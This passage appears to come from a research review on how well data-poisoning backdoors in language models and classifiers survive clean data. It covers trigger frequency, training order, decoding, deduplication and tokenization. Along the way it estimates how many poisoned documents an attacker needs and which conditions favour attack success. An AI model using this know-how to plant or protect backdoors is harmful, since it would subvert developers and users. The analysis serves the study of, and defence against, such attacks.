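A fine-tuning experiment suggests that context can matter a lot. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name Michael, and each answer was a bird name that went out of use after the nineteenth century. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions from Michael in a nineteenth-century style only 8.1% of the time. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from James or Alice with modern bird names as answers, the figure rose to 71.9%. Other names rarely had any effect.

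Clean data without the trigger made the backdoor much stronger, an effect the formula has no term for. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together, so either could predict the old-fashioned answers. A model trained without clean examples tends to associate those answers with the request. When clean examples are added in which other people make the same request and get modern answers, only the name can explain the difference.

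In another experiment, with 30,000 examples in total and a switch to German as the payload, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned and disappeared when all of it was. A pretraining corpus already contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, so a poisoner there probably benefits from the contrast between poisoned and clean text without having to supply the clean text.

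"Michael" is also a very common name, so it must have appeared many times in the pretraining data, followed by ordinary modern English. According to the formula, those occurrences should have outweighed the 600 poisoned examples. They didn't, presumably because the poisoned examples were in chat format and came after pretraining. But none of the clean examples in the fine-tuning data contained the name, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if some of them had.

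### Order and spacing

Document order doesn't affect p, but it does affect the trained model, because each update changes the weights that earlier updates produced. Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random strings with new ones halfway through training, and by the end the models had lost the first set almost completely. This case is extreme because the old strings never came back, but the result agrees with the fine-tuning runs in which a long stretch of clean data removed an earlier backdoor.

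A crude way to account for training order is to count only recent occurrences. Suppose only the last tenth of training matters. If shuffling spreads the poisoned documents evenly through the corpus, N and fD both shrink tenfold and p stays the same. If all 250 poisoned documents fall within the last tenth, they compete with only a tenth of the clean occurrences. For the trigger that occurs once per billion tokens, this raises p in a 15-trillion-token corpus from 1.6% to about 14%. If all 250 come earlier, p is zero.

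Shuffling doesn't remove the gaps between poisoned documents, though. With 250 documents in 15 trillion tokens, the average gap is 60 billion tokens, compared with about one billion in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of gaps in a simplified model. They withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small models learned a little of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while larger ones kept most of what they had learned, so each batch built on the last. Long gaps should therefore weaken backdoors mainly in small models trained on very large corpora.

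### From probability to attack success

The ASR depends on both p and how the model selects its output tokens. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, produces the payload in a share p of responses. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, produces the payload whenever the payload's first token is more probable than any other single token.

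Greedy decoding can greatly help the attacker when the payload has a fixed opening. Suppose the most common word after the trigger in clean text follows it in 10% of clean occurrences. The payload's first word then needs to outnumber only that word, so 250 poisoned occurrences are enough to outweigh almost 2,500 clean ones. For a trigger that occurs once per billion tokens, the break-even corpus grows from 250 billion tokens to 2.5 trillion. The ASR of 49% in the table would become 100%, and the 1.6% would become zero.

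With gibberish the effect is reversed. Its first token is random, so the payload's probability is spread over the whole vocabulary. Even if p is 90%, each random token gets only a tiny share of it, and an ordinary word with a probability of 1% is far more likely than any of them. Greedy decoding could then hide a backdoor that fires nine times out of ten under sampling. Souly and colleagues avoided this by sampling at temperature 1 in their gibberish tests.

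An attacker who can try repeatedly needs a much smaller p. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports results for a single attempt and for 32 attempts (Pass@32). If clean occurrences reduce the success rate to 2% per attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is still about 48%.

### Theories of how poisoning scales

Recent theoretical work mostly addresses other quantities. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoning rate ε, and state that they don't measure attack success. In their pretraining runs, the rise followed a power law, C · ε^a, with a non-integer exponent. This is surprising because they prove that in a smooth model the rise should grow with the square of ε.

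One proposed explanation is that much of the useful signal in text comes from rare, extreme examples. In a simplified regression model, a number q describes how rare these examples are, with a larger q meaning fewer extremes. The damage from poisoning is proportional to the poisoning rate raised to an exponent, which is q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters stays in proportion to the number of samples and 2 − 2/q when samples far outnumber parameters. For q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenfold lower poisoning rate would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

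Neither exponent applies to a backdoor. A few hundred documents among trillions of tokens can determine what a model writes after a rare trigger while barely changing its average perplexity on clean text, so even a perfect theory of average perplexity would not predict the backdoor.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) models the backdoor itself, using regression with many input features. In this theory, raising the poisoned share strengthens the link between trigger and payload when the trigger's signal in the input is weak, but can weaken the link when the signal is strong. The theory treats trigger strength as a quantity that an attacker can adjust, like the brightness of a patch on an image. A fixed string of text has no obvious equivalent, and the trigger frequency f is a different quantity.

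## How often a trigger string appears in trillions of tokens

The trigger frequencies in that arithmetic were all assumed. Researchers can measure actual frequencies in corpora that anyone can download, because several tools now count any string in trillions of tokens within seconds.

### How the counting works

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) counts strings using a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where the text begins with "umbrella" are next to each other, as in a dictionary, so the program finds the first and last and calculates the count from the distance between them. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 20 milliseconds, however long or common the string is. Older tools stored a table of counts, which grows so quickly with string length that most stopped at five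 tokens.

The four corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed total 5 trillion tokens. Besides f, their index gives the tokens that follow a string and how often each one does, which are the clean continuations that a payload would compete with.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text and searches characters instead of tokens. It covered 46 terabytes, including three monthly snapshots from Common Crawl, the web archive from which most open corpora come. The project's *API Endpoint* page now lists seven snapshots, from January to July 2025, of 8 to 10.5 terabytes each.

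In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) audited ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes and counted their most common phrases and their duplicates. To save memory, they replaced each string with a short numerical code in some of these counts. Two strings occasionally get the same code and their counts merge, which hardly affects a common phrase but could add false occurrences to a rare one.

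Sampling is also unreliable for rare strings. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, an audit of Slovak web text (2026), describes a setup that searches the text of one in 13 of 26.5 million documents. If a trigger appeared in five documents, a random sample of that size would miss all five about two times in three.

Models now train on "many trillions of tokens", according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), which adds that outsiders have no access to the data of the most advanced models. The largest corpora on infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page each have about 4.61 trillion tokens, and they include the corpus of OLMo 2 32B, a 2025 open model. The 15 trillion tokens used above for a commercial corpus is an assumption, and is about three times as large.

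### Published counts

The counts below come from the two documentation pages, from Liu and colleagues and from Elazar and colleagues. The last column scales each count to 15 trillion tokens, assuming the additional text resembles the text already counted.

| String | Corpus | Count | Scaled to 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten question marks in a row | C4 (154 billion tokens) | about 9 million | 880 million |
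| A page that begins "In order to login you must be registered" | OSCAR (476 billion) | 1.8 million | 56 million |
| "University of Washington" | RedPajama (1.39 trillion) | 2,349,754 | 25 million |
| "University of Washington" | DCLM-baseline (4.34 trillion) | 3,202,538 | 11 million |
| "RailCompiler: Invalid movement." | The Stack (1.53 trillion) | at least 45 | at least 440 |
| "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" | about 1 trillion | 42 | 630 |

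These figures are only roughly comparable. Elazar and colleagues count words and punctuation marks as tokens and get 154 billion for C4, while infini-gram's tokenizer splits the same documents into 198 billion. The counts for the login page and the RailCompiler message cover only documents that are exact copies of one another, so the strings themselves may occur more often.

The table contains no everyday words, but we can work out a minimum frequency for one of them. Every occurrence of "University of Washington" contains "University", so "University" must appear at least 1.7 times per million tokens in RedPajama, and surely far more often. The frequency assumed for "umbrella", once per million, is therefore modest for a common word.

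Clean occurrences of a word that common far outnumber 250 poisoned documents in a commercial corpus, but the counts are closer for the textbook title. With 42 clean occurrences per trillion tokens, the formula N/(N + fD) gives the payload a probability of 86% in a corpus of one trillion tokens and 28% in one of 15 trillion. The probability is 50% at about 6 trillion tokens, which is within the range that developers now use. Because the next word is "Approach" in all 42 cases, greedy decoding would not give the attacker the advantage it gives when clean continuations vary.

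The RailCompiler message, evidently the output of some program, is about as rare. It is the entire text of 45 files in a collection of source code, though it looks like a phrase nobody would write.

### Why most long strings are absent

Elazar and colleagues estimated how many different words each corpus contains, where a "word" can be a typing error, a username or a fragment of code. C4 has about 760 million, and RedPajama, which includes C4, has about 2.5 billion. The other 870 billion tokens of RedPajama therefore added roughly one new word for every 490 tokens, even though C4 already contained all the common ones. The true rate may be higher, because the totals for the two corpora with the most words are both just under 2^32, which is probably the capacity of the counting table.

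Combinations of words are much more likely than single words to be missing from a corpus. Liu and colleagues checked, at each position in new human-written text, how many of the preceding tokens appeared as a sequence in a 360-billion-token corpus. The last four tokens appeared at more than 90% of positions, but the last seven were absent at half of the positions or more. A seven-token sequence from an ordinary sentence is thus about as likely as not to be absent from a corpus of that size, even though every word in it is common.

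A string's absence from one corpus limits how common it can be in a larger one. If an event never occurs in D independent trials, 3/D is an approximate upper limit on its frequency, with 95% confidence. A string with no occurrences in the 4.61 trillion tokens of the OLMo index should therefore occur at most about 10 times in 15 trillion tokens, far too few to weaken the effect of 250 poisoned documents. Absence from the 260-billion-token corpus of the largest run by Souly and colleagues would be weaker evidence, since it would allow up to about 170 occurrences in 15 trillion tokens. Both limits assume that occurrences are independent and that the larger corpus contains the same kind of text.

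### The chance of a random match

An invented string might also turn up by accident. In a text of L characters, each drawn at random from the 26 lowercase letters, a given string of k letters should appear about

L / 26^k

times. DCLM-baseline has 3.8 bytes per token, so 15 trillion tokens come to about 6 × 10^13 characters. There are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, strings of ten letters, so a given one would appear 0.4 times on average. A string of twelve letters would appear only 0.0006 times. With eight letters the figure is about 290, so "blorvane" would have slightly more accidental occurrences than the 250 poisoned ones.

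Prose consists mostly of existing words, so an invented string is much less likely to appear in it by accident than the calculation for random text suggests. But people do coin names for products and online accounts, and they prefer ones they can pronounce. "Blorvane" is therefore more likely to appear than eight letters without a vowel, though nobody has measured by how much.

Some parts of the web do look random, such as the encoded images, access keys and hashes (strings computed from a file to identify it) that programmers paste in. The odds of finding a given string there depend on how many symbols the format uses. Hashes are usually written with 16 symbols, so a given string of ten such symbols is 128 times as likely in random hash text as a given ten-letter string is in the same amount of random letters. A common encoding for images uses 64 symbols, which makes a given string of ten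 about 8,000 times less likely than the ten-letter string.

Lists can systematically cover a whole range of possible strings. Elazar and colleagues estimate that the English part of mC4 contains 4 billion phone numbers, while only 10 billion different ten-digit numbers exist. In C4, they found pages from a reverse phone directory, all generated from the same template with a different number on each. They also found large collections of pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines.

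Copying affects the count more than any of this. Once a hash or an error message exists, software may reproduce it in hundreds of files. An odd string is therefore likely to appear either not at all or many times, and an average of 0.4 occurrences describes neither case well.

### From the crawl to the training data

The number of clean trigger occurrences a model trains on can differ from the count in a published corpus, because developers remove some documents and repeat others.

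Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, affects boilerplate most. Elazar and colleagues found that 49% of RedPajama's documents had at least one exact copy in the corpus. Keeping one of each would remove about 26% of all documents. If the copies resemble the rest of the corpus, an everyday word would lose about a quarter of its clean occurrences, which matters little when it has millions. But the login page would go from 1.8 million copies to one. Templated pages survive exact deduplication because each differs slightly, and C4 still contains many of them although it has no exact duplicates. Removing near-duplicates would lower those counts too. Deduplication could also reduce 250 copies of a single poisoned page to one.

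Filters for language and quality can make a string more frequent. Infini-gram mini counts about 98 occurrences of "University of Washington" per gigabyte in the January 2025 crawl and 192 in DCLM-baseline, a filtered English corpus. The rate is probably lower in the raw crawl because it includes other languages and a lot of junk, although the two corpora also cover different dates. A filter that removes half the text but none of the pages with the trigger doubles f and leaves the number of clean occurrences, fD, unchanged.

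Filters may also catch poisoned pages, particularly ones that end in gibberish. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so their figure of 250 refers to documents that remain after any filtering.

Training on the whole corpus twice doubles both the poisoned and the clean occurrences of the trigger, so their ratio stays the same. But the second pass might help a model learn a backdoor that has too few poisoned documents to be learned in one pass. Two passes over 125 poisoned documents give 250 exposures, though no one has tested whether these are as effective as 250 different documents.

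Developers also repeat selected sources. The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, includes Wikipedia three times and film subtitles one and a half times. Repeating Wikipedia could nearly triple the clean occurrences of a trigger that is common in encyclopedia articles without adding any poison from ordinary web pages, though it would also triple any poison in Wikipedia itself.

Because `<SUDO>` has angle brackets, a program that extracts text from web pages could mistake it for a formatting tag and delete it, unless the page's author had encoded the brackets to display as text. This would remove both clean and poisoned occurrences. Extraction is often incomplete, however, and Elazar and colleagues found leftover formatting code among the most common phrases in several corpora.

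### When a trigger becomes famous

A previously unused trigger string can start to appear in clean text once people write about it. Since October 2025, `<SUDO>` has appeared in a paper, in Anthropic's account of it and in online discussions, all of which later crawls may collect. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 such pages reach a training corpus and each mentions the string three times. With 250 poisoned documents, these 3,000 clean occurrences would reduce the payload's probability to about 8% by the simple formula. The actual dilution would probably be smaller, because a model can learn to distinguish articles about AI security from the text around a poisoned trigger.

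Some press reports confused the trigger, `<SUDO>`, with the Unix command `sudo`. A case-sensitive search that includes punctuation, such as infini-gram mini's, counts the two separately. Articles and the many pages of Unix instructions that contain only `sudo` therefore don't add to the count of `<SUDO>` and aren't evidence that the trigger was common. How differently a model processes the two strings depends on how its tokenizer splits them.

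Test questions for language models are a loose precedent for a string that spreads after publication. Xu and colleagues found that 12 of 24 widely used sets of questions overlapped noticeably with web corpora. But 67 of the 82 sets that Elazar and colleagues examined did not appear in any of four corpora, so publication doesn't guarantee an appearance in training data. Not every overlap comes from publicity, either. SQuAD, which had the highest rate that Xu and colleagues report (40%), took its passages from Wikipedia.

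Xu and colleagues also found that most of the leaked questions appeared with the correct answer. Coverage of a backdoor can likewise reproduce the trigger with its payload. Anthropic's account includes sample gibberish, and every copy of it is another example of the behaviour that the poisoned documents train into a model. Publicity therefore adds both clean and poisoned occurrences of the trigger, though presumably more clean ones, since most articles mention a trigger without quoting what follows it.

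Godey and colleagues left their two Latin trigger phrases out of their paper, which should keep the phrases out of later crawls for longer. The effect of publicity on `<SUDO>` can be measured by comparing its count in the seven indexed crawls of 2025, which all predate the paper that publicized it, with its count in crawls from 2026.

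## Experiments that vary how common the trigger is

Corpus counts give the number of clean occurrences but not their effect on a trained model. To measure that effect, researchers have to plant backdoors with triggers of different frequencies and compare the results. Nearly all such experiments date from before 2025 and use text classifiers, which assign a label to a whole text instead of continuing it. A typical classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. The poisoner inserts a trigger word into some reviews and labels all of those reviews positive. The payload is the positive label, and the ASR is the share of triggered reviews that the model labels positive.

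### How much poison a common word needs

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) made the most systematic measurements, in *BFClass*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, on 42,500 reviews from the film site IMDb. They tested trigger words that differed in document frequency, which is the share of training reviews that contain the word. For each word, they looked for the smallest share of the data they had to poison to get an ASR above 90%.

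The required share of poison rose almost linearly with document frequency. Li and colleagues drew a straight line under their measurements as a lower bound:

minimum poisoned share = k × document frequency + b.

For BERT, k is about 0.092 and b is about 0.15. b must be a percentage, because Li and colleagues list thresholds of only 65 reviews, or 0.15% of the total, for words that hardly ever occur. If b were a fraction, even the rarest word would require poisoning 15% of the data.

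For example, "director" appears in about 5.6% of the reviews. The line gives a threshold of 0.092 × 5.6% + 0.15%, or about 0.66%, which is 282 reviews. The table below shows other words from their list, with document frequencies calculated backwards from the thresholds.

| Word | Document frequency | Minimum poisoned share | Poisoned reviews out of 42,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charter" | under 0.1% | 0.15% | 65 |
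| "wrong" | 2.9% | 0.41% | 176 |
| "director" | 5.6% | 0.66% | 282 |
| "a" | 78% | 7.3% | 3,097 |
| "the" | 92% | 8.7% | 3,679 |

These thresholds come from the fitted line, so the last row predicts how much poison "the" would need and doesn't record a successful attack.

The effect runs in the direction the competition formula predicts, but the attacks needed much less poison than the counts of clean and poisoned examples alone would suggest. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned 425 reviews for each of five trigger words and reached an average ASR of 95%. One of the triggers, "director", also appeared in about 1,000 clean negative reviews, more than twice the number of poisoned ones. A classifier that treated every "director" alike should have kept classifying such reviews as negative.

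The model could evidently distinguish inserted trigger words from naturally occurring ones. About a fifth of the clean reviews contained at least one of the five trigger words, and half of those reviews were negative. If the model had labelled every review containing a trigger word as positive, its accuracy on clean reviews would have dropped by eight or nine percentage points. Its actual accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without the poisoned reviews.

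The inserted words probably stood out because Li and colleagues put them at random positions, where they rarely fitted the sentence. Their defence against backdoors relies on this poor fit, using a second model to pick the most out-of-place word in each review. It picked "director" in 393 reviews with the same label, close to the number of poisoned reviews, which was 425.

Another comparison changed only the position of the trigger. With "director" as the trigger and 0.5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 99.56% when the word always appeared at the same position and 22.85% when its position was random. Random placement hardly produced a backdoor, since models trained without poison gave the attacker's label to about 17% of triggered reviews. Clean reviews seldom have "director" at exactly the chosen position, so the combination of word and position was rare even though the word itself was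 common.

### Shares and counts

When a requirement is stated as a share of the data, the required count grows with the dataset. For example, 282 reviews are 0.66% of 42,500, and the same share of 4.25 million is about 28,000. But Li and colleagues fitted the line for BERT on a single dataset, so they assumed this growth without testing it.

The assumption is much more plausible for the first term of the equation than for the second. Document frequency multiplied by the number of reviews is the number of reviews that contain the word. The first term is therefore about nine poisoned reviews for every 100 clean ones with the trigger, and it grows with the dataset for the same reason that fD does.

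The second term is what remains for a word that clean reviews never contain. In one dataset, nobody can tell whether this remainder is 0.15% of the data or a fixed number of about 64 reviews. The pretraining experiments favour a fixed number, because a backdoor with a rare trigger needed about 250 documents however large the corpus was. A version of the line that fits both kinds of evidence is

poisoned reviews needed ≈ 64 + 0.092 × clean reviews that contain the trigger.

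With 4.25 million reviews, an invented word still needs 64 poisoned reviews under this version, compared with about 6,400 under the original line. "Director" needs about 22,000 under this version and about 28,000 under the original, so a common word needs far more poison in a larger dataset under both.

Li and colleagues also applied their values of k and b to two datasets of about 8,000 texts, where the threshold for a very rare word was 12 or 13. They used these thresholds only to detect triggers and poisoned 1% of the data for each trigger, well above the minimum. Their detector found every trigger, but this doesn't show that 13 poisoned texts would have been enough to plant one.

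They repeated the measurements on IMDb with two other networks and found that k was smaller in networks with more parameters. That would fit the idea that larger models better distinguish two uses of a word. However, the networks also differ in design and pretraining, so size may not be the cause.

### Weaker effects in two other studies

Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) found in *BadNL* that rare words had only a slight advantage as triggers. Most of their triggers, common or rare, reached an ASR of nearly 100%. On SST-5, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, they compared words ranging in frequency from "film", which occurs 1,162 times, down to "emotional" and "colorful". All of them had an ASR above 95% when placed at the beginning or end of a sentence. In that test, the program blended each chosen word with its context to find a replacement that fitted the sentence.

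Frequency mattered so little because there was so much poison. By default, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the data was poison. SST-5 had several thousand poisoned sentences, compared with 1,162 clean occurrences of "film". They also found that poisoning 2% was enough for their simplest triggers, but they don't report how frequency affected the result at that level.

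Their experiments with grammar as the trigger show a clearer effect. They first rewrote sentences in the future perfect continuous ("will have been losing"), which reviewers almost never use, and got an ASR of nearly 100% on IMDb and SST-5. They then used the present perfect, which appears in 44% of IMDb reviews and 5.3% of SST-5 sentences. The ASR dropped by about ten percentage points on IMDb but only half a point on SST-5.

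Accuracy on clean IMDb reviews also dropped by about ten points, presumably because many ordinary reviews activated the backdoor. A common trigger can therefore fail when the attacker uses it or activate the backdoor when nobody intended it. Chen and colleagues used BERT for SST-5 but, for IMDb, an LSTM, which is an older type of network that reads text word by word. Differences between the two datasets' results may therefore not be due to trigger frequency alone.

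In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) compared four trigger words at a 5% poisoning rate. They inserted the sentence "He is a strong actor" into IMDb reviews and labelled the reviews negative, then repeated the attack with three synonyms for "strong". The table shows the ASR for three of their models. Doc2Vec is an older method that represents a text as a single list of numbers, and RoBERTa is a later version of BERT.

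| Word in the trigger | Occurrences in IMDb | Doc2Vec with logistic regression | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "strong" | 1,681 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| "powerful" | 980 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| "capable" | 433 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| "vigorous" | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rarer the word, the better the attack worked on the older model. The pattern was similar on an LSTM, where the attack mostly failed with "strong" but had an ASR of 100% with each of the other words. Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that models associate rare words with the attacker's label more readily than common ones.

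The test couldn't have detected such an effect for BERT and RoBERTa. Both had already reached 100% with "powerful" at a poisoning rate of 3%, and BERT had done so at 1%, so a rarer word couldn't do better at 5%. A useful comparison would use just enough poison for the attack to succeed sometimes, which is how Li and colleagues found their line.

The trigger was also a whole phrase, and "strong actor" must be much rarer than "strong". BERT and RoBERTa can treat the phrase as a unit, whereas Doc2Vec depends more on which words are present. This could explain why the frequency of a single word affected Doc2Vec but had no visible effect on BERT or RoBERTa. The small differences in the table are also weak evidence. Almost all the published rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy tested each model on about 33 reviews. If so, the gap between "strong" and "powerful" is only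 three reviews.

### Common words that survived clean fine-tuning

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict all of this. It found that a backdoor triggered by "the" still worked after training on clean data that contained thousands of ordinary uses of the word.

Shen and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a model with a backdoor already in it, which an unsuspecting user then fine-tunes for some task. They created the backdoor by training BERT to produce a fixed internal output whenever a text contained the trigger. The user's classifier reads this output, so every triggered text gets the same label. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 clean Amazon product reviews and measured how many times, on average, they had to insert the trigger into a review before its label changed. A lower number means a stronger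 backdoor.

| Trigger | Type of word | Occurrences in the clean reviews | Average insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | neutral | 40,124 | 1.72 |
| "of" | neutral | 15,937 | 2.81 |
| "that" | neutral | 8,055 | 4.29 |
| "going" | neutral | 512 | 2.69 |
| "useful" | chosen for its frequency | 128 | 3.46 |
| "great" | positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| "best" | positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| "bad" | negative | 931 | 14.8 |
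| "disappointed" | negative | 492 | 2.58 |

The most common word had the strongest backdoor, but the first five rows show no clear relation between frequency and strength. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for sentiment hardly changes how a model processes words like "the", which don't indicate whether a review is positive. "Great" and "bad" matter a great deal for that task, so fine-tuning changed how the model processes them and largely removed the backdoor.

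Frequency seems to matter among the sentiment words. The more often a positive word occurred in the clean reviews, the more insertions its backdoor needed, and the same held for the negative words. But there were only three words of each kind, and the more frequent ones may also be stronger signs of sentiment.

Some of the differences between words in the table may also come from the outputs paired with them. Each of the nine triggers in a model had its own fixed output, and Shen and colleagues found in a separate test that the choice of output affected a backdoor's strength more than the choice of trigger did.

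The way Shen and colleagues planted their backdoors before fine-tuning helps explain why "the" survived as a trigger. For each trigger, they trained the model on 20,000 poisoned texts, each containing five extra copies of the trigger, and 100,000 clean texts on which the model had to behave normally. Nearly all of those clean texts must have contained "the", so the model had to learn a backdoor that ordinary uses of the word did not activate. Shen and colleagues report that the backdoor activated only when a text contained enough copies of "the".

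The odd positions of the extra copies of "the" probably helped the model recognise them, as with "director". The number of copies can't fully explain the result, because one or two insertions were usually enough to change the label, even though clean reviews contained "the" five times on average and that count surely varied by more than two between reviews.

This also explains why 40,124 clean occurrences of "the" weakened the backdoor so little. If ordinary uses of the word don't activate the backdoor, the model already handles them correctly and has almost nothing to unlearn.

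The result is therefore compatible with the line that Li and colleagues found. Their clean and poisoned reviews were in the same dataset, so clean occurrences affected whether the model learned the backdoor at all. Shen and colleagues used full control over training to create a working backdoor, then measured how later clean data affected it. Enough clean data weakened even that backdoor. In an experiment with other triggers, most became less effective once the number of clean reviews reached 128,000, and the attack no longer worked after 512,000.

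### Training on triggered inputs with correct outputs

A more direct way to test clean occurrences is to put the trigger into ordinary inputs, pair them with correct outputs and train a backdoored model on the pairs. Researchers do this to remove backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) aims to make the model answer a triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger. Its method edits the model's weights instead of training on examples, but clean occurrences in a corpus train the model toward the same behavior.

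An early example of such training is the unlearning step in *Neural Cleanse*, a defence for image classifiers by Wang, Yao and colleagues. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) applies the idea to models that generate text. It starts with clean prompts and responses, inserts the known trigger into each prompt and trains the model to give the original response. The payload never appears in these training examples, but making the correct response more likely makes the payload less likely.

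*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports that its method reduced the success of three kinds of attack by 99% on average across four datasets. The method reconstructs the trigger, then makes the model worse at producing the payload by reversing the update that a poisoned example would cause. These reversed updates push harder against the payload as it becomes less likely, while clean occurrences push less and less, so the result does not measure what clean occurrences can do.

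Souly and colleagues used ordinary training to weaken their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they aimed their hundred or so examples at the payload instead of the trigger, so their result doesn't show how many uses of the trigger in ordinary text would have the same effect.

Even a removal experiment with the exact trigger would probably overstate the effect of clean occurrences in a pretraining corpus. Removal starts when the backdoor is strong, and one clean example has 45 times as much effect on the payload's score at a payload probability of 90% as at 2%. Removal also adds no new poisoned examples to restore the backdoor, so according to the formula it will eventually disappear completely, whatever the original poison count. In a shuffled corpus, poisoned examples keep arriving, so the outcome depends on the balance between poisoned and clean examples.

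Testing that balance requires training on both kinds of example together. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with near-triggers in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. Their backdoor still worked when the training data included correctly labelled examples with near-triggers, but it needed more poisoned examples. For the exact trigger, the measurements by Li and colleagues are still the closest equivalent, because their dataset contained clean reviews with "director" as well as the poisoned ones.

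### From labels to next tokens

The general relation should carry over to language models, because they also learn by raising the probability of the correct answer. The size of the effect is much less certain, and there are good reasons to expect more competition in next-token prediction.

In a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, half the clean occurrences of "director" already have the label the attacker wants, so only the other half contradict the poison. In a text corpus, hardly any clean occurrence of a word is followed by the payload, so nearly all of them contradict the poison.

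A sentiment classifier can also ignore most words. Training corrects it once per review, and it can usually get the label right without considering "the". A language model has to predict what follows every "the", and training corrects it each time. Shen and colleagues attribute the survival of neutral words to fine-tuning leaving them unchanged. That explanation therefore can't apply to pretraining on ordinary text.

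The classifier results may also overstate how well the attack would work in natural text, because of how researchers insert the trigger. A model can easily distinguish a misplaced "director" from an ordinary one. If poisoned documents used the word in normal sentences, the model would have to learn some other difference between them and clean text.

If "umbrella" appears in one document in a thousand, a pretraining corpus of 15 billion documents has 15 million clean documents that contain it. At the slope for BERT, nine poisoned documents per hundred clean ones, an attacker would need about 1.4 million poisoned documents. The simple formula requires 15 million for an even chance. The estimates differ by a factor of about ten, but both are thousands of times larger than 250. The true number could lie outside this range, because a slope measured on film reviews may not apply to web text.

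Experiments with generative models have so far varied other things, such as the amount of poison, and not how common the trigger is. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in an English-to-German translation model, which added a fixed German sentence to its output when the input contained the trigger. When they poisoned more than about 27,000 of the 4.6 million sentence pairs, three of their four kinds of trigger had an ASR above 90%, but they did not compare common and rare words. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the ordinary word "seriously" as a trigger in FLAN-T5, a model that writes its answers as text. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the attack needed a poisoning rate of at least 5%.

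No published experiment appears to have varied trigger frequency while pretraining a model on human language. The nearest result comes from the DNA models of Koilakos and colleagues, in which a common token blocked a backdoor.

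## How tokenization changes a trigger's rarity

Corpus searches and the classifier experiments measure how common a word or string is, but a language model works with tokens. Competition depends on the trigger's effective rarity, which is how rare it is in the form the model uses to make its prediction. That form may be the whole string, the last token, or some other fragment.

### How byte-pair encoding splits an invented word

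Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from a data-compression technique. The algorithm splits the words of a sample text into characters and counts each pair of adjacent symbols. It merges every occurrence of the most frequent pair into a new symbol, counts again, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary. Merges don't cross word boundaries.

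To encode new text, the tokenizer starts again from the smallest units and applies the merges in order of priority. Suppose it has learned five relevant merges from ordinary English, in this order: a + n, o + r, b + l, v + an, an + e. (These are made up for the example.) It then splits "blorvane" as follows:

| Merge applied | Result |
|---|---|
| none | b, l, o, r, v, a, n, e |
| a + n | b, l, o, r, v, an, e |
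| o + r | b, l, or, v, an, e |
| b + l | bl, or, v, an, e |
| v + an | bl, or, van, e |

The fifth merge no longer applies, because "an" is now part of "van". To join the four pieces into one token, the tokenizer would need further merges, the last of which produces "blorvane". The program would have learned that merge only if the word had been frequent in its sample. A rare string therefore usually remains a sequence of pieces that are common elsewhere. The tokenizer can split real words too, as with "Quartz" in Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:".

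### The same letters as different tokens

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. The best-known odd token, "_SolidGoldMagikarp", starts with a space, which *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) writes as an underscore. Without that space, such as directly after a quotation mark, the same letters need a different token or several. Capitals also matter because "U" and "u" are different characters and take part in different merges. Punctuation can add its own token, like the colon at the end of "Quartz ledger:".

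Such differences can change a model's answer. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", which is a single token, and "fort awesome", which is not. A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

A character search of a corpus can therefore count clean occurrences that don't match the trigger as the model receives it. An extreme case is "rastructure", a token in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B. A character search would find it in every "Infrastructure", but the tokenizer turns that whole word into one token, so the model never receives the token "rastructure" from those occurrences.

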